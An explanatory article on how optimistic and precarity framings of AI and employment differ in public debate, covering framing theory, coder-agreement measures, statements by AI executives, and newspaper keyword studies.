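# Optimistic and precarity framings of AI and work in public discourse: how they differ and how they have been measured

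## Frames, packages, sentiment and stance

Two broad accounts are common in public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) and employment. The optimistic account stresses productivity and new opportunity, while the precarity account stresses job loss and insecurity. Precarity means insecurity of income, hours, status or control at work, and it can grow even when nobody loses a job. Researchers in communication studies, sociology and computer science have tried to measure how often each account appears in newspapers, speeches and social media posts, and how audiences respond.

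The results of studies on optimistic and precarity framings depend heavily on what is counted. Mentions of job loss, positive and negative words, and the explanations writers give for events are different things, but a study of any of them may have "framing" in its title. It also matters how researchers arrived at the two framings. Some find them by looking for patterns in a body of texts. Others define the two categories beforehand and sort every text into one or the other, so the sorting is not evidence that the texts really divide in two.

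### Frames

In a much-cited definition from communication research, Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a particular reading of it. Such a reading can do up to four things: define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral fault and American support for the other side was the remedy.

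The same scheme fits talk about work. A columnist writing about a company that replaced its call centre with chatbots might define the problem as lost wages, blame cost-cutting managers, call the decision unfair and propose a levy on the savings. Another columnist might define the problem as the company's years of poor telephone service, which the chatbots have solved.

Two of Entman's qualifications matter for counting frames. First, a single sentence may perform several of the four framing functions, many sentences perform none, and a text can carry a frame without performing all four. Second, a writer can make a point salient by repeating it, placing it prominently or tying it to a familiar symbol, and even one mention in an obscure part of a text may stand out to a reader whose existing beliefs it fits.

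Omissions are even harder to count. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, few news reports on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster compared it with the safety record of the American nuclear industry, so the idea of a runaway technology went largely unchallenged. A coder who marks only the words on the page will not record the missing comparison.

Psychologists often use "frame" in a narrower sense. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description gave the number of lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. When it gave the number of deaths, only 22 percent chose the identical programme, under which 400 would die. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) follows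 earlier work in calling these equivalence frames, because the information is logically the same in both versions. Emphasis frames highlight different aspects of a story. The two accounts of AI and work are emphasis frames. Their supporters disagree about which facts matter, and often about what the facts are, so an experiment that changes only the wording is a poor guide to their influence.

### Packages and their devices

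In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study that described public discussion of nuclear power in terms of "packages". A package is a frame together with the arguments, examples, catchphrases and remedies that usually accompany it. *The Constructionist Approach to Framing* (Van Gorp, 2007) builds on their work and divides the contents of a package into framing devices and reasoning devices. Framing devices are visible in the text as word choice, metaphors, examples, descriptions and images. Reasoning devices are statements about justifications, causes and consequences, and they correspond to Entman's four functions. They need not be explicit, because a writer can put a fact next to a consequence and leave the reader to infer the causal link.

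According to Van Gorp, a theme that the audience already knows, such as the innocent victim or David against Goliath, holds the devices together. Some devices are so familiar that a single metaphor can call up the whole chain of reasoning. This makes measurement difficult, since the part of the package that carries the argument may not appear in the text.

The nuclear case also shows that packages need not come in opposed pairs. Coverage of nuclear power began with a progress package. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, two others became prominent: a fatalistic "runaway" package, in which the technology has escaped control, and a "devil's bargain", in which society enjoys the benefits now and suffers the harm later. The devil's bargain is neither favourable nor hostile. Someone who says that AI makes office work easier now but will later make office workers unnecessary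 is reasoning in the same way, and a scheme with one optimistic and one pessimistic category cannot classify that view well. According to Van Gorp, journalists could frame the opening of a centre for asylum seekers in at least six ways, including as a shelter for people in need, an opportunity for the neighbourhood and a nuisance on a badly chosen site.

### Diagnosis and response

Sociologists who study protest movements divide framing by task. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of this literature, describes three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it, prognostic framing proposes a solution, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, expresses the first two as questions: what is the problem, who or what is to blame, and what should be done? For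 talk about AI and work, it is usually enough to separate the diagnosis, which is what a speaker takes AI to mean for work, from the response, which is what the speaker wants done about it.

People who agree that something is a problem often disagree about its cause or its remedy. Peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s all feared nuclear weapons but argued bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States disagreed about the remedy, and one group sought abolition while the other tried to save clients one at a time. However, Benford and Snow report some research in which the diagnosis narrowed the remedies that seemed reasonable, though they treat the strength of that link as an open empirical question.

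Two commentators may both expect AI to remove millions of jobs, but one may call for retraining and the other for a legal right to refuse automation. A study that codes only the diagnosis will put them in the same group.

### One sentence, four labels

The terms "sentiment" and "stance" come mainly from the computer analysis of text. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording of a text is. Stance is whether its author is for or against a named target, whatever the wording. Both differ from a frame, and all three differ from a topic. An invented post illustrates the differences: "Great news: the chatbot does my job now, so I am free every day."

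The topic is AI and employment, specifically displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines. The sentiment is positive, since "great news" and "free" are cheerful and no word is gloomy. The stance depends on the target. Most readers will take the post as irony and conclude that its author opposes the employer's decision, but they can't be sure what the author thinks of chatbots in general. The frame is that AI causes job loss. The post offers a diagnosis but no response, and it leaves open whether the employer, the software company or nobody is to blame.

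If the author instead runs a small shop and has handed the bookkeeping to a chatbot, the same words are sincere, the stance towards the chatbot is favourable, and the frame is release from drudgery. A coder who sees only the sentence cannot choose between these readings without the thread, the author's other posts, or at least a written rule about suspected irony.

A text's sentiment may not match its frame, and irony is only the most obvious cause. "The next ten years will be brutal, and the people who learn these tools will come out better paid" combines harsh wording with an optimistic account. "I am thrilled that the union won severance for everyone the chatbot replaced" combines happy wording with an account of precarity. People who share a stance can also use different frames. Of two employees who oppose a new AI tool, one may fear for her job while the other thinks the tool makes too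 many mistakes to threaten anybody's.

In 1993, Entman criticized coders who add up positive and negative messages and treat the total as the meaning of a text. This method weights every word equally and ignores how the statements fit together. Sentiment software has much the same weakness on a larger scale, and different programs can score the same posts differently. A sentiment score may still be a fair measure of emotional tone, but it is misleading when a researcher reports it as the share of optimistic or precarity frames.

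### Units, coders and agreement

Researchers who measure frames must choose a unit, which may be a sentence, an article, a post or a person. The choice affects the result because a single sentence often contains too little to identify a frame, a long article may contain several, and labeling a person requires a rule for combining posts that use different frames. The researchers then write a codebook, a set of definitions with examples and rules for doubtful cases. It also specifies whether a unit can have more than one frame. Multi-label coding allows this. Under single-label coding, coders must choose one category for an article that contains both a promise of growth and a warning of layoffs, and they may well disagree about which.

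Coders, whether people or programs, apply the codebook, and at least two of them should label the same material independently. The simplest check is the percentage of units on which they agree, but coders who guessed would agree some of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 100 posts and decide whether each contains the precarity frame:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
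|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: present** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Coder A: absent** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 posts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Coder A finds the frame in 30 percent of posts and coder B in 25 percent. If each had handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, they would both have said "present" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the posts and both "absent" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, which makes a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

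κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction for chance matters most when a frame is rare. For example, both coders might mark a frame present in only 2 posts and absent in 83, while coder A alone finds it in 8 and coder B alone in 7. Raw agreement would again be 85 percent, but kappa would fall to about 0.13. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles more than two coders and missing labels. By a common convention, researchers rely on an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

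To evaluate a computer program, researchers usually treat human labels as the correct answers and report precision, recall and F1. If a program replaced coder B in the table, it would label 25 posts as precarity, 20 of them correctly, so its precision would be 20/25 = 0.80. It would find 20 of the 30 posts that coder A marked, so its recall would be 20/30, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.73. The 65 posts that both left unmarked do not affect F1. When there are several frames, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each frame. A high F1 means that the program reproduces the human labels, including any mistakes in them.

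### Tests of whether a frame is real

Two coders can agree perfectly about a category that their codebook created, so agreement alone does not show that a frame exists outside the study. Graves-Sandriman restates four criteria that Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson proposed in 1997. A frame must have identifiable conceptual and linguistic characteristics, be common in journalistic practice, be easy to distinguish from other frames, and have representational validity, meaning that people other than the researcher can recognise it. Cappella and Jamieson were writing about news. For social media posts, the natural counterpart of the second criterion is that ordinary users commonly use the frame.

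In Graves-Sandriman's view, many studies fall short of this standard because they list topics and call them frames. "Job losses", for example, is a topic. A minister who says retraining will offset job losses and a union leader who blames employers for them share this topic, but their frames have little in common.

Researchers must also choose between taking categories from earlier work and drawing them from the texts. Ready-made categories make studies comparable, but researchers who use them can miss whatever the categories do not cover. Categories drawn from the texts fit better but are harder to reproduce. Graves-Sandriman combined the two approaches in a study of British news about big data (248 articles) and generative AI (240 articles). The study began with four broad headings: how the news conceptualised the technology, how new it seemed, what it was like to use, and how the coverage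 evaluated it. Within these headings, Graves-Sandriman read 20 articles on each technology closely, recorded 50 themes for big data and 55 for generative AI, and merged them into 11 and 18 groups respectively. Graves-Sandriman then searched the full samples for 235 words and phrases to measure how common the themes were, and checked the results manually because a word count does not account for context. Some frames, such as "revolutionary", appeared in coverage of both technologies, while "human-like" appeared only in coverage of generative AI.

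Van Gorp also recommends starting from the texts and, before counting anything, building a matrix with a row for each candidate frame and columns for its framing and reasoning devices. A frame should also be abstract enough to apply to other issues. The optimistic account of AI and work meets this criterion, since it resembles the progress package for nuclear power. Van Gorp cites research by James Tankard suggesting that coders reach acceptable agreement only when they start from no more than two frames, but warns that reducing the frames to one for and one against may lose the subtlety that framing analysis is meant to capture. A study of AI and work may therefore use exactly two categories more because of its coders' limits than because public debate divides that way.

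Researchers can get around this problem by leaving the packages out of the codebook. In 2008, Jörg Matthes and Matthias Kohring proposed having coders record the separate elements of a frame, such as the problem, cause, judgment and remedy, then using a statistical procedure to group texts with similar combinations of elements. If predictions of job loss, blame for employers and demands for protection appear together much more often than expected by chance, that is evidence of a precarity package that coders were not asked to look for, although the researcher still chooses which elements they record.

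## What the optimistic and precarity packages claim

Few speakers make every claim in either package. The table below groups claims from the public debate of 2025 and 2026 by which part of a frame they belong to, and adds common catchphrases and examples. Each column is a composite, so the table is not evidence that these claims occur together in real speeches or posts.

| | Optimistic package | Precarity package |
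|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Businesses and governments are slow to use a valuable technology | People lose jobs, pay, security or control over their work |
| **Cause** | Caution, old habits, heavy regulation | Technology that can replace people, employers who cut costs, governments that fail to protect workers |
| **Unit** | The task | The job and the livelihood |
| **Time horizon** | The long run, judged by earlier technologies | The present and the next one to ten years |
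| **Who gains and loses** | Consumers, new businesses and workers who adapt gain; some workers lose for a while | Owners and AI companies gain; workers lose, often beginners first |
| **Remedy** | Faster adoption, training, light regulation | Income support, taxes on the gains, a say for workers in how employers use AI |
| **Stock phrases** | Jevons paradox; doing more with the same people | White-collar bloodbath; jobs apocalypse |
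| **Examples** | Spreadsheets, radiologists, one-person companies | Entry-level office staff, handloom weavers, checkout kiosks |

### Statements on each side

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as the start of Amodei's warnings about a "white-collar bloodbath". Optimists more often see the problem as businesses lagging behind the technology. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Sydney conference in May 2026 that the models were already very capable but that their use in the economy was "still very early", according to *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), an account by the event's host, Commonwealth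 Bank.

People who use the precarity framing can predict similar job losses but disagree about the cause. In October 2025 the office of US Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. It titled its report *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, blaming the owners (cited in Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). In June 2026 Amodei wrote instead, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

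Optimists tend to focus on tasks. By May 2026 Amodei had softened his message, saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining tenth "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased total coal use. Four months earlier he had focused on livelihoods, warning of a lasting underclass of people without work or on very low wages. A forecast of 90 percent automation is compatible with both framings, because it leaves people something to do in every job but may also lead employers to employ far fewer of them.

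Warnings usually cover the next few years, while optimists cite a longer historical record. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that about 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had appeared since 1940. Some optimists also look much further ahead. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, contrasts Amodei's warnings with Elon Musk's picture of a future where machines do everything and people live in abundance.

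The two sides also disagree about how the gains from AI will be spent. Optimists expect AI to lower prices or raise profits, and people to spend much of that money on care, construction, hospitality and other work that humans do. According to Tawil, people who fear mass unemployment expect companies to spend the gains on more automation. Amodei's essay describes an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" setting.

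Remedies are a poor guide to a speaker's package, because people who expect mass unemployment and people who expect a boom may both call for sharing the gains from AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, a four-day week without a pay cut, and a public wealth fund (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's June list included training grants, tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. He would add a universal basic income if demand for labour fell permanently. President Donald Trump, whose administration has resisted regulating AI, said, also in June, that he would discuss "giving back" with AI executives and that the public would "become very rich", according to a separate report by Fortune (2026).

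Catchphrases are no more reliable for identifying a text's framing. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) uses the phrase "jobs apocalypse" in its headline to report that Altman did not expect one.

### Displacement and precarity

Sociologists studied precarious work long before chatbots. Kalleberg and Vallas define it as uncertain, unstable and insecure work in which employees, rather than businesses or the government, bear the risks and receive limited benefits and legal protection.

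In *The Precariat* (2011), the economist Guy Standing divided insecurity at work into seven forms, which *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) lists as labour-market, employment, job, work, skill reproduction, income and representation. Labour-market insecurity is a shortage of jobs, so displacement adds to it directly. The other six can grow among people who stay in work. An employer can make dismissal easier (employment), close off promotion (job), raise the pace until people get hurt (work), stop training beginners (skill reproduction), replace salaries with pay per task (income) or refuse to deal with a union (representation).

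AI can affect several of these at once through algorithmic management, in which employers delegate decisions about workers to automated systems. *Introduction to the book* (2026), from a volume on digital labour, describes how online platforms match workers with customers automatically and so control people they do not employ. Conventional employers now use automated systems to select candidates and monitor staff. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review, reports that algorithmic management tends to increase surveillance and reduce autonomy.

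New jobs can be precarious too. AI companies need people to label data and check their systems' output. Tawil includes data labelling in the "ecosystem of human roles" that optimists expect AI to create. *Introduction to the book* calls such work low-paid and insecure, with little social protection, and the 2026 review adds that women and workers in the Global South do most of it. A columnist could truthfully cite a new data-labelling centre as evidence for either package.

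Displacement without precarity is also possible, for example when a company automates the job of a 64-year-old and pays her full salary until she retires. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and official statistics may capture only part of what happens. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger for government action, but warns that pay, security and job quality may all decline while people remain employed.

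Optimistic arguments can also concern job quality. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) considers how technology could make work less burdensome and better. A coder who assigned every mention of working conditions to the precarity package would misread that argument.

### Future job numbers and present job quality

Some labour advocates think the public debate about AI dwells on displacement and neglects precarity. Alex Ash argues this in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* on behalf of the AI team at Purpose, a creative agency that works on social causes. The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed more than 50 experts on technology, labour and narratives, and held roundtables and a workshop. It used the Delphi method, in which researchers refine their questions over several rounds.

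The team identified four dominant narratives: AI makes businesses more productive, AI is too complex for lay people, AI poses an existential risk, and regulation stifles innovation. Ash argues that each weakens workers in a different way. The productivity narrative makes managers feel they must adopt AI quickly to stay competitive, so they skip consultation. Workers then end up using or being monitored by tools whose developers do not understand the workers' jobs. The complexity narrative leaves decisions to technology companies, and the regulation narrative leads to weaker legal protection.

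Ash makes his point about job numbers when discussing existential risk. He argues that talk of distant dangers puts future harms ahead of present ones, and that many discussions of AI and work do the same when they ask how many jobs will exist later and ignore how good jobs are now. On this view, a warning of mass unemployment can hurt workers even if the speaker means to help them, because it makes the harms of scheduling software or surveillance look trivial.

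The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Purpose set out to change how people talk about AI and work, and the *SSIR* article illustrates the narratives with headlines but does not count how often each appears. It also does not show that attention to future jobs reduces attention to present conditions. Ash's opening example suggests the opposite, since the Hollywood strikes of 2023 drew attention to what AI might do to creative jobs, and he thinks this discussion contributed to a win for workers. A better test would be to count both kinds of claim in the same newspapers over several years and see whether one declines as the other grows.

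The 2026 research review gives Ash some indirect support because it lists AI's effects on satisfaction, autonomy and meaning at work as underexplored. However, topics that are underexplored in academic research may not be neglected in public debate.

### Are the packages incompatible?

The two packages share several premises, though commentators often present them as opposites. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, for example, describes company leaders as "splitting into warring camps".

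Both packages usually assume that AI is powerful. Many investors who predict a boom expect AI to soon do much of what office workers do, as do those who predict mass unemployment. HIIG's *Narratives and Power in the Debate on AI and Work* calls this belief in ever wider automation a "technological imperative" and describes it as dominant in current discussion.

Both packages also accept that AI raises productivity, but productivity gains alone don't determine what happens to jobs. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one supervisor. If the shop serves as many customers as before, the supervisor handles four times as many as each cashier did, and the shop has three fewer jobs.

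In general, the number of workers a business needs is its output divided by output per worker. If productivity doubles and sales rise by half, the business needs 1.5 / 2 = 75 percent of its former staff. If sales triple, it needs 3 / 2 = 150 percent. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand, ε. In a simple model with constant elasticity, where the business passes all its savings on to customers and productivity rises by a factor A, prices fall to 1/A of their old level, sales grow by a factor A^ε, and employment changes by a factor

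A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

Employment therefore grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Amodei's tenfold gain in productivity keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much.

Automation has both raised and reduced employment in the past. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23 percent, as they used the machines to make new products. But after mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who considers demand for health care, education and computer code "almost limitless". Tawil is less sure about demand for lawyers, since companies may not sue each other twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

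Most optimists also concede that some people will lose their jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* projects 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030. Optimists can quote the net gain of 78 million, while pessimists can quote the 92 million. Carvalho (2026), in *Three Narratives for the Future of Work*, warns of a "dangerous illusion" in the positive balance. A net figure does not show whether the people who lose the old jobs will get the new ones. A few optimists do not concede any losses. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which directly contradicts the precarity package.

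The main factual dispute is whether enough new work will appear soon enough. Firm predictions on this question contradict each other, but many predictions are conditional. Autor argues that AI could restore middle-class jobs if people use it well, and describes this as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". His argument is compatible with the claim that AI could destroy those jobs if people use it badly.

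Both sides can cite Stanford researchers for evidence about the present. Tawil describes a Stanford study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Axios reports that, according to Stanford researchers, unemployment has risen mostly in the sectors least exposed to it. The two findings are compatible, because employers can hire fewer beginners in the most exposed occupations while unemployment rises mostly in the least exposed sectors.

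The packages also differ on who gets the gains. Optimistic forecasts of growth and pessimistic forecasts of wages can both be correct. Suppose a country's income rises from 100 to 150 while workers' share of it falls from 60 to 40 percent. Workers still receive 60, and everyone else's income rises from 40 to 90. How a country divides such gains depends partly on its politics and on employers' choices. In Anthropic's framework, a firm can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or to do more with the same number.

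One text can contain both packages without contradicting itself. In his June essay, Amodei predicts that AI will let one person build a billion-dollar company, and a few lines later he warns of significant and enduring job loss. A researcher using a codebook for parliamentary speeches with categories for threat and opportunity could apply both to the essay. In surveys, some members of the public also hold both views.

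### Doubters and excuses

A debate between opportunity and insecurity leaves little room for people who think that AI will change work slowly or hardly at all. Tawil therefore divides the debate into three camps:

| Camp | Expectation | Examples Tawil gives |
|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | AI replaces a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade | Dario Amodei, the economist Anton Korinek |
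| The patient | AI displaces and assists workers gradually, over several decades or longer | The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |
| The excited | AI creates more opportunities for workers than it eliminates | Marc Andreessen, the investor Garry Tan |

According to Tawil, the alarmed and the patient disagree about how fast AI will improve and how fast businesses will adopt it, while the alarmed and the excited disagree about how many new jobs will follow. A classification with only optimists and pessimists leaves out the first disagreement.

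The patient camp thinks that AI cannot yet learn and plan as people do, that it makes too many unpredictable errors, and that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Rapid progress since Tawil wrote in April 2026 has weakened the arguments about AI's abilities more than the argument about slow adoption. Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity, even though it clearly worked.

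This camp is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter a great deal eventually. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think companies have greatly exaggerated what it can do, and write that "it's not going to make your job easier". Sentiment software would probably score that sentence as negative, but it is not a prediction of job losses. The organisational researcher Nicky Dries also found a two-way division too narrow. In slides on the future of work, Dries puts sceptics in a separate category, as people who think the future will look much like the present "with a few tweaks here and there".

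Tawil defined his camps by reading prominent contributions, and he writes that they are "not mutually exclusive". The camps are useful for sorting the arguments, but they do not show how common each view is.

Another group accepts that layoffs are happening but doubts that AI caused them. They accuse companies of "AI washing", a term modeled on greenwashing that means crediting or blaming AI for decisions made for other reasons. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. Velastegui also pointed out that AI is expensive and that layoffs can offset the cost. Meta, for example, laid off nearly 8,000 employees after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year.

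Velastegui's two remarks describe different situations. In one, a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In the other, a company dismisses people to pay for data centres, so AI is part of the cause even though no machine has taken over their work. Reports of either case will contain the words "AI" and "layoffs", as will reports of a company that has automated the jobs. To separate the three, a coder has to record what the writer gives as the cause.

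Company statements do not always make clear whether AI caused job cuts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that AI would shrink the workforce over the next few years, and Reuters lists Amazon among companies that have announced the replacement of some jobs by AI. Yet Amazon said it made 16,000 later job cuts to simplify the organisation and renew its culture, and that they had nothing to do with AI. This account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. For the same reason, it is hard for outsiders to prove AI washing, and Velastegui's view is an informed opinion, not a count of cases.

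### Speakers who change sides

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes two conversations, one in which technology executives and AI researchers post about productivity and new kinds of work, and one in which affected workers, engineering managers and journalists post about lost jobs and income. Statements by the leaders of the two best-known AI companies do not fit this division by occupation well.

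On 25 May 2026, at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, "Magnifica humanitas", Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke of "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale" (Olah, 2026). The next day, Altman said in Sydney that he did not expect a jobs apocalypse and that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would have disappeared by then.

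The full remarks differ less than the headlines. Olah gave no date or number, and quickly moved on to how poor countries could share in gains that a few rich countries would make, which he considered a harder problem. Altman said he had seen job loss as a real risk and that "it still may" happen. Reuters printed this qualification, but Commonwealth Bank's own article left it out, so two coders working from different accounts of the same interview could reasonably disagree about how optimistic Altman was.

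Business interests do not easily explain the contrast either. Reuters mentioned that OpenAI was preparing to go public, which would give Altman a reason to sound reassuring, but Anthropic has also filed confidential draft papers with the US securities regulator.

People within Anthropic disagree as well. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contained many tasks that people use Anthropic's Claude models to automate. This counts against the idea that AI is already replacing workers wholesale. Lichtenberg also presents it as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory's forecast of no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI covered only the following year, while Amodei's original forecast allowed up to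 five years.

Amodei's emphasis changed several times. After his warning in May 2025, he urged readers to avoid "doomerism" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which also contained the passage about a lasting underclass. He talked about rising productivity in May 2026 and about enduring job loss again in June. Altman moved only away from alarm; Tawil still listed him among the alarmed in April 2026, a month before the Sydney interview. In June, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Microsoft's head of AI had also retreated from earlier comments about the automation of white-collar work.

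The share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause major job cuts also fell, from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026, according to the ifeng summary of a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Autor suggested that technology leaders may have changed their tone because they noticed that the labour market had not collapsed, or because they realised that it is bad business to say your product will wreck the economy. Only the first reason would mean that they had changed their minds, and their public statements don't show which one applies.

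## Newspaper studies by hand coding, keyword search and topic model

Newspapers hold the longest record of public talk about AI and work. Researchers have measured it mainly by searching for phrases, using a statistical model to group words that occur together, or reading the articles and coding them by hand. Nearly all the news they studied predates 2025, and most of it predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the percentages below describe an older debate than the one between Amodei and Altman.

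### Keyword search

In a keyword study, researchers represent a frame by a list of phrases. They count how many of the articles mentioning AI in a chosen collection also contain a phrase from the list. The method is quick even for millions of articles, and anyone with the same collection and list will get the same count. But the researchers must define the frame before writing the list, so they cannot use the count to tell whether the frame exists.

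Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, used this method at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames. "AI Competition" covers races between countries or companies, and "Killer Robots" covers autonomous weapons. The other two resemble the precarity and optimistic packages:

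| | World Without Work | Economic Gold Rush |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | AI replaces human labour instead of augmenting it | AI raises productivity and creates great wealth |
| **Some of the search terms** | mass joblessness; livelihoods; global useless class; winners and losers; fourth industrial revolution; "replace" or "displace" close to "job" | productivity dividend; AI revolution; golden opportunity; labor productivity improvement |
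| **Articles, 2012–2020** | 688 | 670 |
| **Peak as a share of AI articles** | 2015 | 2018 |
| **Share of AI articles in 2020** | 0.5 percent | 0.6 percent |

The researchers chose both frames themselves after looking through AI coverage in many outlets, and they wanted a set that included positive and negative views. The four frames together appeared in only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent of those that mentioned AI. Much of the rest was product promotion, financial reporting or passing mentions. Newspapers kept writing about job loss after 2015, and 301 of the 688 World Without Work articles date from 2020 alone, but the frame's share of AI coverage fell because AI coverage in general grew faster.

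Some of the search terms separate the packages poorly. "Fourth industrial revolution" counts as a sign of job loss, but business leaders who promise growth also use the phrase often. The sentence "AI will not replace your job" fits the pattern for World Without Work. The frame's description is also broad enough to include the arguments that AI will create new jobs as it displaces old ones and that it will help countries with low birth rates, both of which belong to the optimistic package. One of the illustrations is a *New York Times* headline, "A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss", which is about the worry of losing control at work, and so about precarity without displacement.

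The search also missed many articles. The team read a sample of 250 to check for missed articles and found six that used one of the frames. That is 2.4 percent of the sample, close to the 2.6 percent of AI articles in which the search had found frames. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found, and its recall was only about 0.5. An estimate based on six articles is very rough, but it is a reason not to read much into a difference between 688 and 670.

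The choice of sources matters even more. The collection included services that distribute company press releases, and they supplied about 43 percent of all the AI articles:

| Source | Economic Gold Rush | World Without Work |
|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire | 301 | 78 |
| *The New York Times* | 7 | 79 |
| CNN and CNN International | 21 | 107 |
| *Forbes* | 96 | 81 |
| Seeking Alpha (investment news) | 80 | 107 |
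| All sources | 670 | 688 |

Without the three press-release services, 610 articles contain World Without Work and 369 contain Economic Gold Rush. The totals are nearly equal only because they include press releases, in which companies write about themselves. The collection lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* because LexisNexis, the study's database, did not cover them.

Imbrie and colleagues counted the people and organisations named in each group of articles. World Without Work articles named Donald Trump more often than anyone else, and seven of their top ten people were American politicians. AI companies made up 41 percent of the organisations named in Economic Gold Rush articles but 26 percent in World Without Work articles. US government bodies made up 7 and 24 percent respectively. An article can name a president or a company without quoting them, so these counts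 do not show who made the argument.

The Ford Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with inequality, funded a second keyword study, *How the US Media Covers the Future of Work* (Ndulue, 2019). It asked the news-research project Media Cloud how common fear-driven narratives such as "robots are coming for our jobs" were, compared with narratives that treat the future of work as an opportunity to address the inequities of capitalism. The foundation supplied both categories. The second is closer to the remedies that people propose when they worry about precarity than to the optimistic package, because it doesn't include productivity or new jobs.

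Media Cloud searched US news from 2018 for stories that combined a technology term, such as "robots" or "algorithm", with a workforce term, such as "jobs" or "employees". It then added any matching pages that these stories linked to, for a total of 30,167 stories from 3,094 sources. Fewer than 2 percent had "robots" and "jobs" in the same sentence as "take", "steal" or "destroy". Inequity came up in 17 percent of the stories, but it appeared in the headlines of fewer than 2 percent of those.

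The count for inequity is eight times the count for fear of robots, but the two are not directly comparable. The robot count requires three particular words in one sentence, so it leaves out a story about software that eliminates clerks, while the inequity count includes passing mentions. The categories also overlap, because many stories about inequity included the argument that automation would make it worse and that a universal basic income might help.

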